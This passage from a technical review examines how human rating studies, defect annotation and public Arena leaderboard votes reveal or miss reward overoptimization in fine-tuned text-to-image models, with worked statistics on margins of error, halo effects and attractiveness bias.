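| Direct-Align | 23.030 | 1.223 | 4.373 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 23.040 | 1.118 | 4.275 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

PickScore and ImageReward, neither of which was used in training, rose for every fine-tuned model, but four of the five got fewer excellent grades overall than the base model. The share of excellent grades was 5.3% for the base model, 3.1% for ReFL and 3.7% for DanceGRPO. DeQA, the image quality score, also rose for ReFL and DanceGRPO, so a team that checked either model with these three scores would have concluded that the images had improved.

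One held-out score, GenEval, did fall, from 0.678 to 0.656 for ReFL and to 0.585 for DanceGRPO. This was a warning sign, but a poor guide to what annotators disliked. GenEval also fell for SRPO, whose images they liked far more than the base model's, and it fell slightly less for Direct-Align, whose images they liked less. ReFL had the lowest overall rate but a smaller GenEval loss than DRaFT-LV or DanceGRPO. GenEval checks whether the right objects appear in the right number and place, so it does not penalize flaws such as oily skin.

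The scores also reflected the improvement poorly. SRPO's ImageReward was almost the same as the base model's, and its average on HPSv2.1, the model that supplied its reward, did not change. Direct-Align had the highest ImageReward of the six, but its overall excellent rate was 3.9%, compared with 29.4% for SRPO. SRPO had the highest PickScore, but only by 0.01.

Shen and colleagues also measured realism automatically, as the HPSv2.1 score with "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt minus the score with "CG Render" in front. This measure correctly put SRPO first and DanceGRPO last, but it rose from 0.463 to 0.470 for ReFL, even though ReFL's rate of excellent realism grades had dropped by a third. It also isn't a held-out score, because it uses the same reward model as the training, and SRPO trains on a similar difference.

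### How far the result can be trusted

The excellent rates are low, so the differences between them are based on few ratings. With 500 prompts and five annotators, each model received 2,500 ratings, of which about 130 were excellent overall for the base model and just under 80 for ReFL. The rates seem to count individual ratings rather than one combined verdict per prompt, since combined verdicts on 500 prompts would make every rate a multiple of 0.2%, and 5.3% is not.

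The standard error of the difference between two rates is

√( p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n )

The standard error of the difference between ReFL and the base model is 0.57 percentage points, so the drop of 2.2 points is about 3.9 standard errors. A design effect of 2.2 reduces this to about 2.6, still above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The same calculation for the other drops, again with a design effect of 2.2, gives these figures:

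| Drop from the base model, in standard errors | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| DanceGRPO | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Direct-Align | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| DRaFT-LV | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

DanceGRPO's results are the best argument for rating these qualities separately. Its drops in the overall rate and in aesthetics could be due to chance, but its loss of realism is clear. The overall rate alone would not have established that anything had gone wrong. Shen and colleagues describe the flaws in its images as too much gloss and strong highlights along edges.

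Direct-Align's 2.1 for realism deserves less weight because one or two of the twelve comparisons may pass the threshold by chance. The design effect is also an assumption, taken from studies of votes on image pairs. Raters may agree more or less about a rare top grade than they do in those votes.

Counting only excellent grades discards much of what annotators recorded. Consider two invented models:

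| Invented example | Excellent | Good | Pass | Fail | Average (4 = excellent, 1 = fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 2.65 |
| Model B | 3% | 75% | 21% | 1% | 2.80 |

Model A has the higher excellent rate, but most users would be better off with model B, which fails far less often. ReFL could in principle resemble model B. Its excellent rate dropped, so it makes fewer outstanding images, but its images are not necessarily worse on average.

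The realism grade also depends on which images appear together, because annotators mark down flaws that stand out against the others. Next to a very natural SRPO image, a slightly waxy picture from the base model looks worse than it would alone. This affects the base model and ReFL alike, so the comparison between them probably still holds. But comparing the base model's 8.2% with a realism rate from another study would be a mistake.

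Annotators also graded faithfulness, but the main table has no column for it. Those ratings would have been useful because GenEval fell for every fine-tuned model, and they would show whether people noticed. The share of images rated excellent overall is a lower limit on the share rated excellent for faithfulness, because an image must be excellent on faithfulness to be excellent overall. This gives a useful limit of 29.4% for SRPO. The limit for DanceGRPO is only 3.7%, and the true rate could be almost anything above that, so the table doesn't show whether annotators noticed its large GenEval loss.

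Shen and colleagues were also testing their own method with their own instructions. They designed SRPO to improve realism and fine texture, and the instructions list oily surfaces and simple textures among the flaws. Hiding the models' names only partly guards against bias, because SRPO's images look distinctive and raters may recognise them. Shen and colleagues also wrote the code for ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and a team has less reason to tune a rival method carefully than its own.

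None of this is likely to explain an increase from 5.3% to 29.4%. It matters more for the rival methods' small drops in realism, which support the paper's argument that those methods exploit the reward model. Direct-Align is a useful comparison because it is the team's own method and also lost realism.

### Studies with 80 prompts and a few friends

Most teams do not have trained annotators. In *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) asked nine collaborators, relatives and friends to grade images from 1 to 5. Their method, Curriculum DPO, uses a reward model to rank many images for each prompt. It trains the generator first on pairs that are far apart in the ranking, then adds progressively closer pairs.

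The team made one form for faithfulness and another for aesthetics, for each of two generators. Each form had 80 prompts with four images in random order: one from the base model and one each from DDPO, Diffusion-DPO and Curriculum DPO. For aesthetics the reward was the LAION predictor. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on that form are more interesting than the paper makes them sound:

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION score, animal prompts | LAION score, varied prompts | Human aesthetics grade |
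|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.52 | 5.43 | 3.510 |
| DDPO | 5.82 | 5.67 | 3.454 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.71 | 5.62 | 2.906 |
| Curriculum DPO | 5.82 | 5.71 | 3.664 |

The training reward rose for all three fine-tuned models, but people liked the DDPO images only about as much as the base model's and graded the Diffusion-DPO images 0.6 points lower. Croitoru and colleagues write that the human study confirms their automatic results, but it confirms only which model came first. The Diffusion-DPO result is clearly overoptimization, and a study with nine acquaintances as raters was enough to detect it.

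Such a study cannot reliably detect smaller differences. If grades have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points and a correlation of 0.3 between raters, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 0.2 points. Diffusion-DPO's loss in ratings is well outside this margin, but Curriculum DPO's gain of 0.15 over the base model is within it.

The forms have two further weaknesses. The aesthetics form asked people to grade by personal preference, so their ratings could also reflect realism and other qualities. And since each task had its own reward, the faithfulness form apparently showed only images from models trained for faithfulness, and the aesthetics form only images from models trained for aesthetics. If so, nobody rated the faithfulness of images from the models trained for aesthetics, which is where a trade-off between the two would appear.

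In *FestDPO*, a study of similar size from September 2026, Lee, Sim and colleagues adapted DPO to generators that make an image in only one or a few steps. They trained on people's choices from Pick-a-Pic, without a reward model. Fifteen collaborators, lab members and friends graded images for 80 prompts from 1 to 5 on faithfulness and aesthetics. The images came from the base model SDXL-Turbo, FestDPO and two rival methods, PSO and DrPO.

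| Model | Faithfulness | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo (base) | 3.683 | 3.149 |
| DrPO | 3.696 | 3.158 |
| PSO | 3.767 | 3.286 |
| FestDPO | 4.199 | 3.860 |

Each of the fifteen raters gave FestDPO the highest average on both questions. The automatic scores barely reflected this preference. FestDPO's LAION score was only 0.03 to 0.05 points above the base model's, depending on the prompt set, while the human aesthetics grade rose by 0.71.

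PSO shows that a held-out score can also fall when raters see no decline in aesthetics. On prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, its LAION score fell from 6.09 to 6.05, but raters' aesthetics grade rose from 3.10 to 3.53. Only 31 of the 80 prompts came from that benchmark, so the gain is not much larger than its margin of error, though the ratings show no sign of damage.

Individual raters agreed only loosely in both studies. In the FestDPO study, Lee and colleagues report an average rank correlation between two raters of 0.35 for faithfulness and 0.32 for aesthetics. Croitoru and colleagues report 0.34 on a related measure, Kendall's tau. Averages are much steadier than single grades. For k raters with an average correlation of r, the reliability of their mean grade is roughly

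k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If ratings correlate at 0.35 between raters, the average of fifteen raters has a reliability of 0.89, so a second group of fifteen similar people would grade the images in much the same way. But if friends of machine learning researchers share a liking for polished digital art, averaging more of their ratings makes the result more stable without making it more representative.

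The raters also worked fast. Those in the study by Croitoru and colleagues took 15 to 20 minutes for 320 images, or three to four seconds per image, and the FestDPO raters typically took 36 minutes for 640 grades, about the same pace per grade. In three seconds, a rater can see that a picture is attractive or that the zebra has no bicycle, but will often miss that the zebra has five legs. Neither study had a separate question about realism, which might have prompted raters to check for such errors.

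### The halo effect

Separate ratings help only if raters judge each quality independently. Raters may instead show a halo effect, letting a good impression of one quality raise their ratings of others. For example, a rater who finds an image beautiful may rate it as more faithful without carefully checking it against the prompt.

This is a particular problem for finding overoptimization, because the halo grows with the quality that the training improves. Suppose fine-tuning raises aesthetics by 1 point on a five-point scale and lowers true faithfulness by 0.2 points. If each extra point of beauty adds 0.3 points to the faithfulness grade, the change that the study measures is

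−0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = +0.1

The team would report a small gain in faithfulness when there was a loss.

Grades for different qualities were correlated in the study by Shen and colleagues. Annotators graded 8.2% of the base model's images excellent on realism and 9.8% excellent on aesthetics. If the two grades were unrelated, only about 0.8% of images would be excellent on both. But 5.3% were excellent on all four qualities, so at least that many were excellent on both realism and aesthetics. This may be partly because some prompts are easy, some annotators are generous, or good images tend to be good in several ways. These figures are not enough to determine how much of the overlap is due to a halo effect.

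The FestDPO study has the same ambiguity. Raters gave both grades on one screen, and the four models ranked in the same order on both. FestDPO may have improved both qualities, or it may have improved only one and that grade influenced the other. Separate forms like those of Croitoru and colleagues reduce the problem, because raters don't have a fresh aesthetics grade in mind when they judge the match to the prompt.

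Using different raters for each question can further reduce the halo effect. One group can rate aesthetics without seeing the prompts, and another can rate faithfulness. This doesn't remove the effect entirely, because the faithfulness raters still see how attractive the images are.

Yes/no questions about content leave less room for it. For the prompt "four giraffes beside a red truck", a form could ask:

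- Are there giraffes?
- Are there exactly four?
- Is there a truck?
- Is the truck red?
- Are the giraffes beside it?

The faithfulness grade is then the share of questions answered yes. An image with three giraffes and everything else right gets 80%, even if the lighting is beautiful. GenEval does something similar with an object detector, and *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* (2023) uses software that answers questions about images. Shen and colleagues' instructions also tie the faithfulness grade to the share of elements present, but annotators estimate that share at a glance instead of checking a list, so a good overall impression can still raise the grade from 85% to 90%.

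Such lists take work to write, and they suit some prompts better than others. "A melancholy street in the style of an old woodcut" has few parts to count, and raters must again rely on impression to judge whether the street is melancholy. Questions can also depend on each other. If there is no truck, the image also fails the questions about the truck's colour and the giraffes' position, so it loses three points for one mistake. A team can avoid this by skipping questions about missing objects.

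A team could also measure the halo by taking images it has already used, making a second version of each with warmer light and richer colour, and giving the two versions to different raters. For prompts that don't specify light or colour, both versions are equally faithful, so any consistent difference in the faithfulness grades is a halo. The team would then know how much good looks alone could raise the faithfulness grades in its study.

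## Asking raters to look for defects

A rater who is choosing a favourite has little reason to count fingers. Even when a study mentions defects, its question often mixes them with everything else. For the human evaluation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the annotator picked the image with better overall quality, "including realism, coherence, and freedom from obvious artifacts". (That evaluation also had only 30 prompts and one annotator, who was an author of the paper.)

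Some researchers ask raters directly what is wrong with an image. This makes the answers depend less on how attractive the image is, but it encourages raters to find faults that aren't there.

### The worst of three

Shen and colleagues asked a question of this kind in a small test separate from their main ratings. They trained three versions of FLUX.1 with Direct-Align, using PickScore as the reward. They trained one only on the earliest quarter of the noise levels, where the layout forms, another only on the last quarter, where texture and colour form, and the third on the whole range. They also switched off the discount that normally gives late steps less weight.

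For each of 200 random prompts, annotators saw one image from each version. They were asked whether any of them showed "hacking artifacts, such as being too saturated, too smooth, or lacking image details", and then told to "Mark the worst as hacked."

The version trained on late steps got 77% of the marks, the version trained on the whole range 17% and the early version 6%. If the three were equally good, each would get about 33%. Counting each prompt once, the margin of error on the 77% is about six points, so late-step training clearly did the most visible damage. Shen and colleagues think that late-step training overfits to PickScore's preference for smooth images. ReFL and DRaFT also concentrate on late steps, but this test didn't include them.

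Shen and colleagues call these figures hacking rates, but each is a version's share of the "worst" marks, which is why the three add up to 100%. The 77% therefore does not mean that 77% of the late version's images were damaged. If the late version's images were always slightly smoother than the others, annotators could mark them nearly every time, even if nobody would mind the difference in normal use. And if all three versions gave everyone waxy skin, two of the three waxy images would go unmarked on every prompt.

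The early version's 6% therefore doesn't prove that its images were free of defects, since they may only have been better than the other two. The test also can't show whether early-step training did any harm, because the row didn't include the base model's image. An annotator could in principle answer that none of the three images had a defect, but the reported rates add up to 100%, so they don't include any such answers. The share of prompts with no visible defect would have been more useful than any of the three rates. To get an absolute rate, a team could ask a yes/no question about each image separately and include the base model's image without a label.

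### How scores rank clean and distorted images

Human labels can also show whether an automatic score ranks defective images lower. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair were made for the same prompt, and people judged one clean and the other visibly distorted. The team then checked whether each score ranked the clean image higher, counting a tie as half right.

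| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| LAION aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on average, and with 202 pairs, a score between about 0.43 and 0.57 could be due to chance. HPSv2 and DeQA both fall in that range. The result for DeQA is worrying because researchers use it specifically to check for lost image quality. The LAION predictor did worse than chance, scoring the distorted image higher in 118 pairs. Random guessing would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

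UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score images, reached 0.65. It gave both images the same score in 92 pairs, but when the scores differed, it scored the clean image higher 78% of the time. It therefore missed many defects but seldom scored the distorted image higher. ImageReward rarely produced a tie, and it scored the distorted image higher in almost a third of the pairs.

A held-out score with an accuracy near 0.5 can't warn of this kind of damage. If nothing else about the images changes, then

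change in average score = rise in the share of distorted images × (average score of distorted images − average score of clean images)

If a score ranks distorted and undistorted images about equally, the bracket will usually be close to zero, and the average score will hardly change whether 5% or 50% of the images are distorted. If training adds 30 percentage points of distorted images, and score differences within pairs follow a bell curve, the average HPSv2 score would fall by about 0.02 standard deviations of those differences and the average ImageReward score by about 0.14, while the average LAION score would rise. A modest improvement in colour could hide either drop.

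The 202 pairs don't cover every type of damage. Many of the prompts appear to be simple, such as "a photo of a bird above a scissors", and the distortions Hong and colleagues emphasize are structural, such as misshapen tennis rackets or a human body with a bear's head. The test also left out PickScore, one of the most common held-out scores. DeQA did fall sharply when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a KL penalty, so it can detect some kinds of degradation. A drop in such a score is therefore worth investigating, though a steady one is weak evidence that the images are sound.

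Hong and colleagues also built a detector by asking a general vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled examples, and reached an accuracy of 0.80. If those examples overlap with the test pairs, this figure overstates the detector's accuracy. Even so, asking a model about defects seems to work better than asking it for a general score.

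They then trained the smaller version of Janus-Pro with the detector as a second reward alongside HPSv2. With GPT-4o as the judge, the realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetics score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

### Marking where the defect is

A rater who has to point at a defect must locate it rather than report a vague bad impression. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), annotators searched each image and marked points on anything implausible or contrary to the prompt before grading it. Each point covered a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height.

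The annotators for *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024) drew boxes around badly generated faces, torsos, arms, hands, legs and feet. Some errors have no exact location. If a figure has three arms, for example, it may be impossible to say which one is extra. In such cases the annotators boxed the whole figure.

Raters can mark defects more precisely with a brush. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), raters painted over the regions that looked wrong to them, and the researchers calculated the fraction of the image's pixels that were painted. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.82 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.89). This was substantially better than with a single rating for the whole image, and extreme disagreements disappeared.

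The painted area is a poor measure of how bad a defect is. A sixth finger may cover less than 1% of a picture and ruin it, while a slightly plastic-looking wall may cover 40% and bother few people. A team that uses the brush should also report how many images had any marks. Oversaturation is hard to mark with any of these tools because it affects the whole image.

### Defects that show only beside the base model's image

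Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report the most recent search for defects in a reward-tuned model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a successor to FLUX.1, using one reward from a preference model trained on about five million public votes and two from checklists of yes/no questions about each prompt. They then audited 205 failure cases from the best checkpoint and found two recurring defects.

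One defect was unrequested garbled text, such as strings of nonsense letters on a napkin. The other was a drift towards photorealism when the prompt named another style. When the prompt asked for an illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish picture-book author, the base model kept to the storybook style, while the fine-tuned model produced something closer to a photograph.

Ban and colleagues give no count for either defect. The audit may also have missed defects in attractive images. The base model's image clearly won in a model-judged comparison on 204 of 1,000 test prompts, and the 205 failure cases probably come from much the same set. If so, the audit would have excluded images that beat the base model's, such as an attractive photograph produced for a storybook prompt.

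The two defects call for different questions. Raters can spot garbled text or a third arm in a single image because they know what words and bodies look like. Photorealism is a matter of degree, and a rater who sees only the fine-tuned model's storybook scene doesn't know how painterly the base model would have made it. The shift is obvious when the rater sees both models' versions side by side.

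Ban and colleagues built this difference into their training. A model judge checks every image for garbled or meaningless text. If the prompt specifies a non-photographic style, the judge also compares the image with the base model's image for the same prompt and picks the more photorealistic one. It compares each pair in both orders. Human raters could make the same two judgments.

Oversaturation, smooth skin and missing detail are also matters of degree, so raters will probably notice them more reliably with the base model's image alongside. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tests whether vision-language models understand visible defects. For some of its images, the researchers added the defect by editing, and they showed annotators the reference image next to the edited one to help them find the changed region.

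Raters who only compare images can miss defects that both images share. If both models draw a hand with six fingers, a rater who is asked only about differences has no reason to report the extra finger. A thorough study would therefore show each image alone first, and then the pair.

Whether something counts as a defect can also depend on the prompt. Ban and colleagues class "cat in red moccasins" as an open prompt, which leaves the model free to add scenery, and a prompt for a spaceship "with no background" as strict. Two of the authors sorted 400 prompts into strict, neutral and open, and their labels matched an automatic classifier's for 77.8% of the prompts. The match was 89.5% when the only question was whether a prompt was strict. Since judgments about what a prompt allows can differ this much, the instructions should tell raters when an unrequested object is a fault.

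The new checks barely changed the overall vote. The model judge preferred the fine-tuned model's image to the base model's 63.5% of the time with the checks and 64.2% without them. But the share of wins that came from clean text rose from 3% to 9% when the checks were added.

### False alarms

People who are asked to find something wrong with a picture tend to report something. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, avoided asking "Is the image photorealistic?" partly because participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. Instead, they mixed 149 real photographs with 450 generated images and had more than 50,000 people judge which were real. The real photographs serve as a control, since calling one of them fake is a false alarm.

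In a study of reward fine-tuning, images from the base model can serve as a control. Raters see them one at a time, unlabeled and mixed in with the fine-tuned model's images, and answer the same question about each. If raters flag 38% of the fine-tuned model's images as defective, the team can't tell whether fine-tuning changed the defect rate without knowing what percentage of the base model's images they flag.

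An invented example shows how to use the control. Suppose that 10% of the base model's images and 30% of the fine-tuned model's really have defects. The hit rate is the share of defective images that raters flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that they flag. Then

share flagged = defective share × hit rate + clean share × false-alarm rate

| Invented example | Neutral question | Leading question |
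|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| Base model's images flagged | 26% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned model's images flagged | 38% | 55% |
| Difference between the models | 12 points | 10 points |
| Difference ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate) | 20 points | 20 points |

Without a control, a team that used the leading question would report defects in 55% of the fine-tuned images, nearly twice the true share. With the control and both rates, the team recovers the correct increase of 20 points with either question. The leading question still makes the increase harder to distinguish from chance, because it produces a smaller measured difference between the models. With 300 images per model and one rater per image, the difference is 3.2 standard errors for the neutral question and 2.5 for the leading one.

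To measure the false-alarm rate, the team needs images that several people have examined slowly and agreed are clean. The base model's images are not enough, because some of them are defective. The team can measure the hit rate with a set of images that have confirmed defects, and pairs like those of Hong and colleagues would provide both sets.

This correction assumes raters are equally suspicious of both models' images, which may be wrong. Many people associate a glossy, saturated look with AI and might flag a glossy image with no defects. Suppose only 10% of each model's images are defective, but the false-alarm rate is 20% for the base model and 35% for the glossier fine-tuned one. With a hit rate of 80%, raters would flag 26% and 39.5%, almost the same result as when the fine-tuned model had three times as many defects. To tell the two situations apart, the team has to measure the false-alarm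 rate on clean images from each model separately.

### Defects that are not on the list

A checklist helps raters find the defects its designers expected. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) had annotators mark structural faults in people, animals and objects, with separate categories for faces, hands and limbs. A storybook scene that had turned into a photograph would pass such a checklist if all the hands were right. Shen and colleagues asked raters about saturation, smoothness and detail, which would not have prompted them to report nonsense letters on a napkin.

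A complete list of defects is hard to write in advance because the defects change with the reward. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compares rewards for virtual try-on, in which a model dresses a person in a garment from another picture. Training on pass/fail criteria blurred the fabric, probably because a smooth garment has fewer pattern errors. Training on a single overall score led to stronger colour and contrast. The paper's own reward, which counts errors, reduced these problems, but the model sometimes altered the background. A checklist based on the first model's mistakes would have missed these background changes.

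Raters can report unexpected defects if they describe what looks wrong in their own words before they see any list, because someone who has just read "too smooth" will look for smoothness. Kamali and colleagues collected 34,675 comments and used them to revise their categories of defects. Besides anatomical defects, the categories include objects that could not work, violations of physics and scenes that are unlikely in the culture shown. In a fine-tuning study, somebody who doesn't know which model made each image could sort the comments. Any complaint more common for the fine-tuned model would then go on the next checklist.

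Free comments take longer to collect and analyse, and raters may sense that an image looks artificial without being able to say why. The list also stops being an independent check once a team trains on it. When Ban and colleagues rewarded images for passing their two defect checks, the win rate over the base model was 52.6%, as measured by the model judge. The win rate was 63.5% when passing earned no reward and a failed check cancelled any positive preference reward.

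## Blind public votes on live leaderboards

In all the studies so far, the research team chose the prompts and the raters, but in a public arena, anyone who visits the website can write prompts and vote. Arena, formerly LMArena, is the largest one for images, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models each make an image, and the visitor votes for one of the images.

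According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and then draws new models for the next round. Votes from people who already knew the names don't count towards the ranking. Labs can enter unreleased models under codenames. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to labs and other businesses.

### From votes to ratings

Arena fits a rating to each model so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, which *PICABench* (2025) also uses for comparisons of edited images, the formula is

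expected win rate of A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Only the gap matters. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. The latest games therefore count most, which makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for a model with fixed weights. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, describes the switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the full set of votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Many people still call the result an Elo score.

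A leaderboard can rate two models without comparing them directly. If a base model wins 45% of its votes against an opponent rated 1168, and the fine-tuned version wins 55% against the same opponent, their ratings are about 1133 and 1203. The rating formula then predicts that the fine-tuned model would win 60% of votes against its base. Like any comparison through a common opponent, this prediction depends on consistent preferences.

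### The results for FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4

Ban and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models this way in 2026. They trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, then the highest-rated open model on the leaderboard. Stage 1 of their method combines the preference reward with the checklist rewards. Stage 3 averages the weights of the Stage 1 model with those of a second model trained with the checks for garbled text and unwanted photorealism.

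| Model | Arena score | Published margin | Gain over base | Expected win rate over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, base | 1132.8 | ±14 | | |
| FLUX.2-dev, Stage 1 | 1190.3 | none | 57.5 | 58.2% |
| FLUX.2-dev, Stage 3 | 1202.1 | ±13 | 69.3 | 59.8% |
| Ideogram 4, base | 1204 | ±4 | | |
| Ideogram 4, Stage 1 | 1223.5 | ±13 | 19.5 | 52.8% |

The gain for FLUX.2-dev is far too large to be chance. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin of error on their difference is √(14² + 13²) ≈ 19 points. The true gain is then plausibly between 50 and 88 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 57% to 62%. For comparison, Microsoft AI advertises a gain of 79 points over its previous image model in *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

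Ideogram 4 improved much less. Arena ranks one model securely above another only when their intervals don't overlap. The fine-tuned model narrowly meets this test, as its interval begins at 1210.5 and the base model's ends at 1208. The test is strict, so the gain is probably real. But the difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the gain could be as small as 6 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%.

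The base models also differ in how well they serve as controls. Ban and colleagues probably entered a fresh copy of FLUX.2-dev, because its margin of ±14 is wide for a model that had been public since November 2025. They report using the same generation settings for all versions. For Ideogram 4, they compared their model with the existing public entry. They used Ideogram's official settings, but any remaining difference in how the two were run would count towards the 19.5 points.

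Going from Stage 1 to Stage 3 raised FLUX.2-dev's rating by 11.8 points. If the Stage 1 rating also has a margin of about ±13 points, the margin on the difference is about ±18 points, so the public vote doesn't establish that Stage 3 is better.

Ban and colleagues don't report how many people voted, but the margins give a rough idea. In a January 2026 snapshot of LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena*, a model with 11,601 votes had a margin of ±6. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so a margin of ±13 suggests between 2,000 and 3,000 votes. Most of these votes probably concern different prompts, so they provide more information than the same number of votes in a study where five raters judge each pair.

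A lab that enters several versions and publishes only the best one gets an inflated score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises this practice among chatbot developers. With a margin of ±13, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 10 points too high on average, which is half the gain for Ideogram 4. The best of two would score about 4 points too high. Ban and colleagues published the ratings of both FLUX.2 versions, and this kind of selection could not produce 69 points.

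### When the voters also trained the reward

The leaderboard votes are new and come from people who didn't know which models they were judging. However, the preference reward is based on roughly five million public votes cast on the same website between April 2025 and June 2026, and the 10,000 training prompts also came from that site. The voters' taste is therefore not independent of the reward, even with blind voting. All six authors are affiliated with Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the site, though blind voting limits how much that interest can affect the result.

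A reward model trained on votes can go wrong in two ways. It can mispredict what voters like, for example by giving high scores to a pattern of noise that no voter would choose. Fine-tuning will exploit that error, but new votes will expose it because people will reject the noisy images. The reward model can also correctly predict voters' preference for something superficial, in which case new voters from the same population will approve of the result.

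Suppose Arena's visitors choose the glossier of two otherwise equal images 60% of the time. A reward model trained on their votes will also score glossier images higher. A generator that learned only to add gloss to every image would then win 60% of votes against its base and gain 70 points, about as much as FLUX.2-dev did. Ban and colleagues' model clearly learned more than that, since two of its rewards check the content of the image. But the rating alone can't show how much of the gain came from better images and how much from gloss.

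Whether this is overoptimization depends on whose preferences the model is meant to serve. If the developer wants to please Arena's visitors, a glossier image that those visitors prefer is an improvement. An illustrator who needs matt watercolour would see the same change as damage.

Ban and colleagues could have partly separated the voters from the reward, because they also trained versions with PickScore instead of the Arena-trained reward. PickScore was trained on the preferences of a different website's users and on images from older generators. Model judges also preferred the best of these versions to the base model, so the method doesn't depend entirely on Arena's votes.

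The leaderboard results don't identify the reward used to train the deployed models, but the appendix suggests it was the Arena-trained one. The appendix labels the served Stage 1 images "champion" and uses the same label for one of the two models in the Arena-trained Stage 3 average. The public therefore seems to have voted on the versions tuned most closely to its own preferences. A public vote on the PickScore version would be a more independent check, though not a fully independent one, because PickScore's data came from similar volunteer voting and the training prompts would still come from Arena.

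The Stage 1 FLUX.2-dev model gained 57.5 points, even though it appears to be the same model in which the team's own audit had found nonsense lettering and storybook scenes turned into photographs. The defects may have been rare, or voters may have missed or forgiven them. A developer who looked only at the leaderboard would have had no reason to search for them.

### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) report evidence for a superficial preference of this kind in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, either by image quality or by aesthetic preference. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Each participant also rated how attractive every face was.

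Mannering and colleagues then looked only at the two real photographs in each set, which could not contain a generator's mistakes. People tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked about quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference). People who took longer over the survey seemed less biased, but with so few participants that could be chance.

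The study doesn't fully isolate the effect of attractiveness. A flattering photograph may also have better light or sharper focus, but the analysis assumes the real photographs were about equally good. The same person also made both judgments, so liking an image may have raised its attractiveness rating rather than the reverse.

Mannering and colleagues estimated the effect on a leaderboard by turning the rankings into simulated matches between real and generated faces. When they picked the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated one from each set, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of votes. When they picked the more attractive real face and the less attractive generated one, the real faces led by only about 12 points.

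The 124-point distortion is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The selected faces differed by 34 points on a 100-point attractiveness scale, and two competing generators are unlikely to differ that much on every face. Many arena prompts also don't involve faces. But a much smaller bias could still account for a 20-point gain.

Reward models show the same preference. Mannering and colleagues edited faces one attribute at a time, such as hair colour or nose shape, and measured how the scores changed. Of 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). Its correlation with ImageReward was only 0.30, possibly because the instructions for ImageReward's annotators put less weight on personal taste.

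Optimizing such a score can override the prompt. The team gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise HPSv2.1. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while the attractiveness of the faces, which a separate model estimated on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. A voter who judged mainly on looks might well have approved of the final images, even though they showed nearly the opposite of what the prompt described.

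Arena reported in early 2026 that FLUX.2-dev did worse than its peers on portraits. If fine-tuning made its faces prettier, some of the 69 points in Ban and colleagues' result may have come from portraits. Arena publishes separate portrait ratings, so a breakdown by category could show whether this happened, but Ban and colleagues report only the overall score.

### The "AI look"

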